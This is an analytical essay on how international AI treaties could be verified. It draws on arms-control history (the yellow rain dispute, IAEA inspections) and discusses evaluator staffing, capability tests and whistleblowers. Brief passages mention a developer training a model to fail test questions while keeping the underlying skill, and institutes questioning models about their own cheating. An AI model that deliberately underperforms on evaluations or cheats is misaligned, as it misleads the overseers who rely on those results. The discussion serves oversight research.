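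In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down noticed under a microscope that the yellow material was mostly pollen. American officials explained the pollen by suggesting that the Soviets had added it to keep the poison in victims' lungs. Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, proposed that the spots were honeybee droppings. In 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild bees in Thailand release a shower of yellow droppings over an acre or more. The bees were flying too high to be easily seen. Villagers in China had mistaken a similar shower for poison in 1976.

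The testimony also proved unreliable when investigators checked it. Early interviewers had spoken only to refugees who said they had seen attacks, and had asked leading questions. From November 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments re-interviewed some of the witnesses. One man who had claimed to have seen attacks now said that others had told him about them. In seven months, the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. The government never publicly acknowledged the team's negative conclusions, which Meselson and Robinson learned of from declassified telegrams.

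The United Nations could not settle the matter because Laos and Vietnam refused to let its investigators in. In December 1982, its experts reported that the allegations were unproven but that they could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. Britain, Canada and France publicly supported the American charge, while Australia was openly sceptical. The United States kept repeating the charge, and *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) notes that it appeared in that year's presidential report on Soviet compliance. In 2001, Tucker called the affair a persisting mystery and wrote that the United States had still not retracted the charge.

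Meselson took part in the dispute from early on, so his account is not neutral. Defenders of the charge have argued that the reports of attacks matched independent intelligence on military operations. But no other laboratory that tested the same material reproduced the key Minnesota result, and nobody recovered a contaminated munition, so the evidence now strongly favours the critics. The dispute went unresolved because the accused states did not allow an inspection and the accuser did not withdraw its charge.

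AI inspectors would have a big advantage over these chemists. Toxin samples can decay, run out or become contaminated, but every laboratory can test an exact copy of the same model weights and confirm with a hash that it has the right file. Inspectors could follow the rest of the chemists' advice directly. At least two independent laboratories should run the test, and each should also run it on control models known to lack the forbidden skill, preferably without knowing which models are the controls.

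### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

No state has yet accused another of breaking an AI treaty, but the US government has been publishing tests of its main rival's models since 2025. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that several DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones and warned that their security weaknesses and censorship might threaten developers, consumers and US national security.

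CAISI measures censorship by asking each model a set of questions and calculating how far its answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It used an expanded set of questions for an evaluation published in December 2025 and warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with those in the DeepSeek report. A treaty verifier that changed its questions between inspections would likewise struggle to show that a model had become more dangerous.

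CAISI next evaluated a DeepSeek model in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and judged V4 Pro the best Chinese model so far, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to NIST, CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

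DeepSeek could raise reasonable objections to the eight-month figure. A finding that a model lags rests on low scores, which are only lower bounds on what the model can do, and part of the gap could come from prompts and tools that suited American models better. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and a different set of nine might give six months or ten. Enforcing a capability ban would require evidence that V4 Pro could do a particular dangerous thing, and even an accurate figure for the gap would not provide it.

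A Chinese official could also object that the censorship score mixes technical measurement with political judgement, since CAISI's work is partly meant to "counter authoritarian influence". CAISI could reply that customers have good reason to want to know whether a model is politically biased. But a treaty laboratory that published censorship scores alongside hacking scores would find it harder to persuade Beijing that the hacking scores were impartial.

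Public weights partly answer these objections, because a Chinese laboratory can download V4 Pro, run the public benchmarks with better prompts and publish its own scores. CAISI's reports also have no formal consequences, so nobody has needed a procedure for replies or retests. Their headline figures are still widely reported. The eight-month figure, for example, reached Digital Today's readers through Gigazine, a Japanese website.

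CAISI's incentives could also change under a treaty. A low score for a Chinese model now supports the view that the United States is ahead. Under a capability ban, a high score would support an accusation that China had violated it, so American evaluators would have much more reason to look for prompts that produce high scores. Chinese evaluators testing an American model would have the same incentive.

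### Who has to prove what

When the United States accused the Soviet Union of treaty violations in the 1980s, it partly reversed the burden of proof. In 1988, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. On that reasoning, poor instruments count as evidence against the accused, so the accuser has little incentive to improve them.

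Putting the whole burden of proof on the accuser would not work well either, because the accused state controls its own data centres, logs and staff, and could defeat most charges by withholding access to them. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to discourage this. A treaty could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has committed the suspected violation, or it could make the refusal a separate, procedural violation.

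The yellow rain case supports the second option. Laos and Vietnam kept UN investigators out, so a presumption of guilt would have meant convicting them of toxin attacks that probably never happened. A procedural charge of refusing entry would have been accurate and easy to prove. Such a charge might be too weak for AI, however, if a state would rather accept the penalty for refusal than let inspectors find a forbidden training run. The penalty for refusal would have to be close to the penalty for the violation itself.

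The burden of proof could also shift as a case progresses. After an alarm, the inspected state would have to explain what its chips had been doing, since it would know best. If inspectors found the explanation inadequate, they could demand more access. The IAEA can seek a special inspection on similar grounds, when it considers a state's information and explanations insufficient for it to do its job. The verifier would have to prove its case to an agreed standard only at the point of a formal accusation.

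The parties could set that standard as a number, such as a 95 per cent probability, or odds of 19 to 1. The alarm in the earlier example would leave the odds at 0.36 to 1, so the verifier would need further evidence at least 53 times as likely to appear at a guilty site as at an innocent one. But the parties would disagree about the starting odds, because those depend on how often states cheat. A treaty could avoid that argument by specifying the evidence required, such as matching results from two laboratories.

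### Test questions the accused cannot see

A state accused because of a test score would want to see the questions, and with good reason, since one task in the joint exercises named the wrong file and one question was based on an expired copyright. But once a developer has the questions, it can train its next model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. Questions about weapons might also be dangerous to circulate.

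Past disputes show the drawbacks of secrecy. The US government classified the exact values in its seismic formula, so Soviet scientists could not check the calculation behind the accusation. The Soviet Union supplied yields for five past tests and apparently agreed to their publication, but the US government still refused to release them, so independent seismologists could not use them to test the formula.

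A treaty could allow an accused state to see part of the test. Before the inspection, the verifier would give the state a hash of every question and its scoring rule, to prevent either side from changing them later. If the score led to a charge, the verifier would draw half the questions at random and hand them over with the model's answers. The state could check that half for faults, and the verifier could keep using the rest. With 100 questions, the standard error would be about 7 points on each half, compared with 5 on the full set, and every dispute would use up 50 questions. The verifier would need a large stock of questions and people who could keep writing more.

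A small panel with experts from both sides could examine the secret half in a secure room and report only whether it had found a fault. But the experts would remember what they read, so questions about especially dangerous skills might have to stay with a third country that both sides trusted.

A retest run by either state's laboratory alone would raise the same problem, because the other state would suspect it of grading in its own side's favor. The 1988 nuclear experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which both sides measure the same event with their own instruments and compare results. For AI, both laboratories and a third from a neutral country could test identical copies of the weights in a trusted cluster. They should use fresh questions drawn from the same pool, because a fault in the original questions would otherwise give all three the same wrong result.

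### Acting on an ambiguous result

Many findings would be worrying enough to pursue but too weak to support an accusation. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses for such cases, starting with a request for clarification. For this step, they recommend a permanent consultative commission like those used in past arms-control agreements. For example, an operator that had smoothed its power draw to protect the electricity grid could explain this before anyone made the matter public.

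If questions did not settle the matter, the verifier could open a focused investigation of the suspect site, sampling more of its chips, logs and staff than it could check at every site. The IAEA does something similar when it re-establishes the physical inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive. The inspected party bears part of that cost, so honest operators have a reason to keep good records.

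The next measures would be more intrusive. Tests that normally report only "pass" or "fail" could report more detail, at some risk to trade secrets. People could also inspect the declarations directly, starting with the inspected party's own employees, who may already have access to the material. As a last resort, the verifier's staff could read the code, but this would give up the confidentiality that the rest of the system protects.

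In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that a state shut down some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. A pause would guarantee that no violation continued on the declared chips, but idling 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day at the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in one estimate. If the verifier in the earlier example imposed a week's pause at a site of that size after each of its 73 false alarms, honest operators would lose about $245 million a year.

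A pause would have to come quickly to be useful, since a forbidden run may take only a few days. Baker and colleagues point out that faster detection has limited value if clarification and political deliberation take days. Parties to a treaty with a low compute cap might therefore need to authorise short pauses in advance, under strict conditions, or accept that the investigation will often begin after the run has finished.

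The last response is a partial penalty, or a full penalty imposed with some probability. It is meant to deter a state from committing a serious violation through a series of steps, each too ambiguous to prove. If parties imposed such a penalty whenever they thought a violation at least 60 per cent likely, and their estimates were accurate, up to two in five of the penalised states would be innocent. States might accept that risk for a temporary increase in inspections, but probably not for trade sanctions.

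## Staff and training of evaluators and treaty inspectors

Following up an ambiguous result requires staff who can question the operator, recount the chips and defend a finding that the accused state will dispute. The IAEA recruits and trains people for the nuclear equivalent of this work, whereas the AI institutes have hired mainly people who can test models.

### Two workforces

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the British science and technology department that runs it. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* calls it the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. It has separate staff who analyse samples, maintain equipment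 and study information from other sources.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities that year at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International also reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is roughly 40 days for each of 350 inspectors, so inspectors spend most of their working year away from the sites.

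*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of the operational regular budget. That is about €490,000 per inspector, although the money also pays for laboratories, equipment and support staff. Member states have frozen the agency's regular budget at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, while the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing. By comparison, Australia's AI institute has A$29.9 million for four years.

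UK AISI's main constraint is the labour market. In 2024, it took its hiring difficulties to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people UK AISI wanted as among "the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". A temporary post is one way around the usual hiring rules. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing who joined on a 24-month appointment of this kind.

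Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the AI Security Institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. The institute advertised its most senior job at £100,000 to £162,500 a year (*Director AISI*). The IAEA has offered a tax-free base salary starting at $84,672, plus allowances, for a post that calls for experience in designing training. The two jobs are too different to compare directly. An AI inspectorate would have to compete with chip companies and AI developers for many of its recruits.

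### Six months of training

A new nuclear inspector needs a degree, at least five years of relevant experience and some knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium mining to waste. The degree can be in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations. According to the IAEA's *Job Description* (2025), the contract lasts 36 months, and recruits spend the first six in training.

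The introductory course brings people from these different backgrounds to a common level. Vidaurre-Henry, Lichliter and Killeen (2001) explain that it teaches nuclear accountancy, the use of seals and cameras, and how to measure material without damaging it. The IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) describes a class of 13 who took written and oral tests and finished with an exercise at an operating nuclear power plant.

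The course now has ten modules, and 11 new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Training continues after the course, and the agency ran 78 staff courses that year, 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities that member states made available.

An AI inspectorate that copied this model would train 22 people a year, in two six-month courses of 11. Shavit's sampling scheme for a world with ten million chips needed about 232 inspectors, who would take more than ten years to train even if nobody left. Larger classes would help, but the inspectorate would also need data centres where recruits could practise, and companies might hesitate to let trainees open their server racks.

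UK AISI hires people who already know most of the job. Its advertisement for a research post asked for knowledge of how frontier models are built and trained, experience with evaluations and safety research, and the ability to write code efficiently. Hiring this way suits a body that has to test the next model within weeks. New staff have less need for a common course, but they also have no shared training in inspecting a site whose owner may be hiding something.

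### From a declaration to a finding

Before visiting a site, inspectors read the state's declaration, the results of earlier visits and data from remote cameras to work out what they should find. On site, they audit the facility's accounts and operating records and compare them with the state's reports to the IAEA.

Inspectors then check that the material matches the records. They count items, measure some of them with calibrated instruments, and compare the building with its declared design. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material since the last visit. In 2021, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, according to the IAEA.

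Inspectors also collect samples of nuclear material and of the surrounding environment. They must keep a record of everyone who handles each sample, called a chain of custody, because the state could otherwise claim that someone had swapped or contaminated it. They ask facility staff about discrepancies, then write up the visit back at the office. A group of specialists compares the inspectors' results with everything else the agency knows about the state, and senior staff review the group's work.

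Each step has a plausible AI counterpart, though the institutes' published work comes close to only some of them:

| Inspector's step | AI counterpart | Nearest work at an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare from the declaration | Compare the chip register and declared training runs with power contracts and satellite images | Reading a developer's documents before a test |
| Audit records | Reconcile chip purchases, job logs and electricity use | Checking the logs of the institute's own tests |
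| Count and seal | Check serial numbers, read meters, seal server racks and cables | None |
| Take samples | Collect hashes, logged answers or weights and record who handled them | Recording the model version and settings used in a test |
| Question staff | Ask engineers to explain jobs that do not match the declaration | Technical discussions with developers, who usually want to help |
| Write a finding | Say whether the evidence proves a breach, and answer the state's objections | Reporting what a model can do |

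The last row does not show how much the working habits of evaluators and inspectors differ. An evaluator can report a range of plausible scores and leave the decision to someone else. An inspector also reports uncertainty, but must write for a reader who will check every page for mistakes, and may have to explain years later why one chip count differed from another.

Evaluators will find the part of the planning that deals with how a state could obtain material for a weapon more familiar. Before the IAEA decides how often to visit a state, its analysts map the possible routes to that material and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less and as long term if five or more. They give the most attention to short routes and those that involve the most sensitive material. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from member states helped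 the agency define a model secret facility with standard processing times.

UK AISI reasons about models in a similar way. Its research agenda describes fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes and are borrowed from the nuclear and aviation industries. Staff also break a dangerous ability, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into smaller abilities and test each one. The same people could probably learn to map a state's routes to a forbidden model, such as a hidden cluster or the distillation of an older model. They would need much shorter time categories than the IAEA's, because some of these routes could take days.

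### Skills the institutes have and lack

The institutes are strongest at elicitation and adversarial testing. By the time it published its research agenda, UK AISI had built more than 80 automated tests of hacking skills. It also uses "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and AI work together on a model to find the most it can do and the least human help it needs to do it. Verifying a treaty that limited capabilities would require this skill, and few people outside the developers have it.

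The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has experience handling secrets, since it tests unreleased models and works with Britain's cybersecurity centre and defence laboratory. Adam Beaumont, who has served as its interim director, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. An inspectorate would need such experience to protect both itself and the companies it visits. According to heise online, the Bush administration wiretapped Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, because it considered him too lenient towards Iran.

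*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a reason these skills would be hard to replace: it argues that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but must be as capable as the inspected party to verify a capability. This claim is too strong for successes, which a reader of ordinary skill can often confirm from a transcript. It is more persuasive for low scores, which only someone skilled at elicitation can judge.

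Counting chips is closer to counting centrifuges, and an inspectorate could staff it with people who have never trained a model. But the rest of the physical work would require several professions that are not part of model testing:

- chip and data-centre engineers, who can tell whether a cluster's hardware and cables match its declared design;
- hardware-security specialists, who can examine chips, meters and seals for tampering;
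- signal analysts, who can judge whether an unusual power reading comes from training, lawful inference or a faulty sensor;
- accountants, who can reconcile chips and chip-hours across many sites and months;
- intelligence analysts, who can combine customs records, satellite images and tips;
- treaty lawyers, who can say what inspectors may demand and whether the evidence amounts to a breach.

UK AISI does not publish the full scope of its methods and goals, so it may already employ some of these people. Many of them work elsewhere in government, including analysts in intelligence agencies, customs staff who can trace goods, and arms-control lawyers in foreign ministries. A government that wants to build a verification team could start by lending staff from these bodies to its AI institute, or institute staff to them.

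### What employees can reveal

Some evidence of a violation exists only in people's memories. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe are personnel-based: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They rate all three similarly, as quick to set up but of unclear reliability.

In a formal whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and say whether it was true. Verifiers would meet these employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. To protect trade secrets, the parties would agree in advance on a narrow set of questions. Interviewers would ask similar questions but would look for contradictions between the answers of people who might be lying. Baker and colleagues note that better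 lie detectors would help, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

The more people who take part in a violation, the more likely it is that at least one will report it, just as more random checks on a training transcript make detection more likely. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. It would be 57 per cent for the 85 core contributors alone and 18 per cent for a team of 20. Employees do not decide independently, though. A state could silence all of them at once by threatening their families, or make each person much less likely to report by choosing only loyal people.

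Whistleblowing has a mixed record in past treaties. The Iranian whistleblowers are one success, and Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But thousands of people kept the Soviet Union's huge illegal biological weapons programme secret for more than a decade, until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

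Human sources can also cause false alarms. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the US government used his story in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. The leading questions in the yellow rain interviews also produced unreliable testimony. Nobody can calculate a detection probability from such cases, because violations that stayed secret are missing from the record. But the cases suggest that an inspectorate should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, and should train its interviewers to avoid leading questions.

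Evaluators have little experience of interviews in which they must win the trust of a frightened employee. UK AISI asks developers technical questions and has questioned models about their own cheating, but its staff do not normally conduct such interviews. Police officers, journalists and former weapons inspectors would be better teachers of this skill.

Automation could weaken verification that relies on people to reveal violations, because a violation will need fewer human accomplices as AI systems take over more engineering. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest that models trained to refuse to help with violations could report them. Anyone who removed that behaviour would know about the violation.

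### Australia's two offices

Australia has both kinds of expertise in one capital, with no formal link between them. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) handles the country's obligations on nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear testing, and works with universities and national laboratories on new verification techniques. The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025, is an advisory body with no explicit verification mandate, and ASNO's remit does not extend to AI.

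In September 2026, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed that the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) and Australia's AI institute jointly plan a research programme on AI verification, open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. ASNO would contribute its knowledge of how governments and inspectors work together, and the AI institute its contacts with frontier developers and other countries' institutes. The paper did not suggest that ASNO should verify AI treaties.

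The country could also provide sites for experiments. It has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. The article suggests voluntary pilots, possibly on power monitoring, in which operators install monitoring equipment and give researchers access. Researchers could test detectors on a real building, which they have so far had to simulate, and inspectors could later train there.

Part of Australia's political case is that it has no frontier AI developer, so it has no domestic company to favour and little to gain from stealing a rival's methods. The article compares this with Australia's role in 1996, when, as a state without nuclear weapons, it took the stalled text of the nuclear test ban treaty to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

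The same article concedes that China is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral, and proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead. Australia's AI institute also depends on American goodwill. An agreement between the Australian government and Anthropic provides for joint safety evaluations with the institute, but the White House showed in September that it could quickly interrupt a similar arrangement with Britain. Research on meters, seals and chip counts would be less vulnerable to such interruptions, because Australian researchers could do it in domestic data centres without a frontier model.

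### Twenty-four nuclear tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for a counterpart in model development and computing to each of 24 IAEA tools. She considers each counterpart's technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts then check the entries by hand, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. A version for AI governance could track model releases, patents, company statements and chip shipments. A research group could build it without permission from any state or developer.

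Voluntary reporting comes next, with medium feasibility. States can send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, and send it more often. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of their computing use, incidents and outside audits. Some might add these to avoid stricter laws.

Krawec gives a low rating to the third tool, an itemised inventory. Nuclear facilities must list the type, quantity, form and location of all their material. A data centre could similarly list its chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, and send the list confidentially to a verifier. The main obstacle is that no international body has the authority to demand such a list.

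These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool soon, not how much it would prove. The inventory would be far more useful for compute accounting than the other two, since public sources miss secret purchases and a dishonest developer would leave them out of a voluntary report. But Krawec attributes the IAEA's strength to comparing a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and information from other sources, so a database built now could later help inspectors spot gaps in an inventory. Running it would also give a first group of analysts some practice.

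She also proposes a global research initiative on verification, perhaps within an existing body such as the OECD's Global Partnership for AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like UK AISI to consider verification as one of several "big bets", in partnership with ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. They warn the institute not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. If a verification programme borrowed the best evaluators, it could weaken the testing that a capability limit would need.

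### Retraining and automation

The staffing gap may be smaller than it appears from these lists. The IAEA trains chemists, engineers and international relations graduates as inspectors in six months. Evaluators already know how developers build models, which is the AI equivalent of knowing the nuclear fuel cycle, and many could presumably learn to audit job logs or examine a chip register. An inspection team can also divide the necessary skills among its members.

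The comparison is limited because nuclear recruits learn established procedures from experienced inspectors, with instruments that other specialists have spent decades refining. An AI course would have no such procedures to teach yet, and six months is too short to turn a language-model researcher into an expert on chip tampering. Retraining seems most realistic for record audits and inspection planning, and least realistic for hardware security.

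AI tools could take over some of the routine work. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* reports that the IAEA already uses machine learning to analyse satellite images and scientific publications when checking whether declarations are complete. The agency has also authorised the use of a robot to check spent fuel in storage ponds, and Australia's support programme has developed computer-vision software to help the robot operate on its own. In a data centre, similar tools could read serial numbers from camera images or search millions of log entries for undeclared work.

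So far, such tools have assisted inspectors rather than replaced them. The IAEA still carried out more than 3,000 field activities in each of 2023 and 2024. The IAEA workshop report *Emerging technologies workshop artificial intelligence for nuclear verification* recommends keeping human oversight and documenting how the agency uses AI. The tools also need large, unbiased datasets, and a state could try to mislead them with fake images.

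Under an AI treaty, the best tool for reading an American company's logs might be an American model, whose output Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust. American inspectors in China could face the same problem with Chinese models. Both sides could use an open-weight model that each had examined, or run their own models on the same records and send people to investigate where the results differed.
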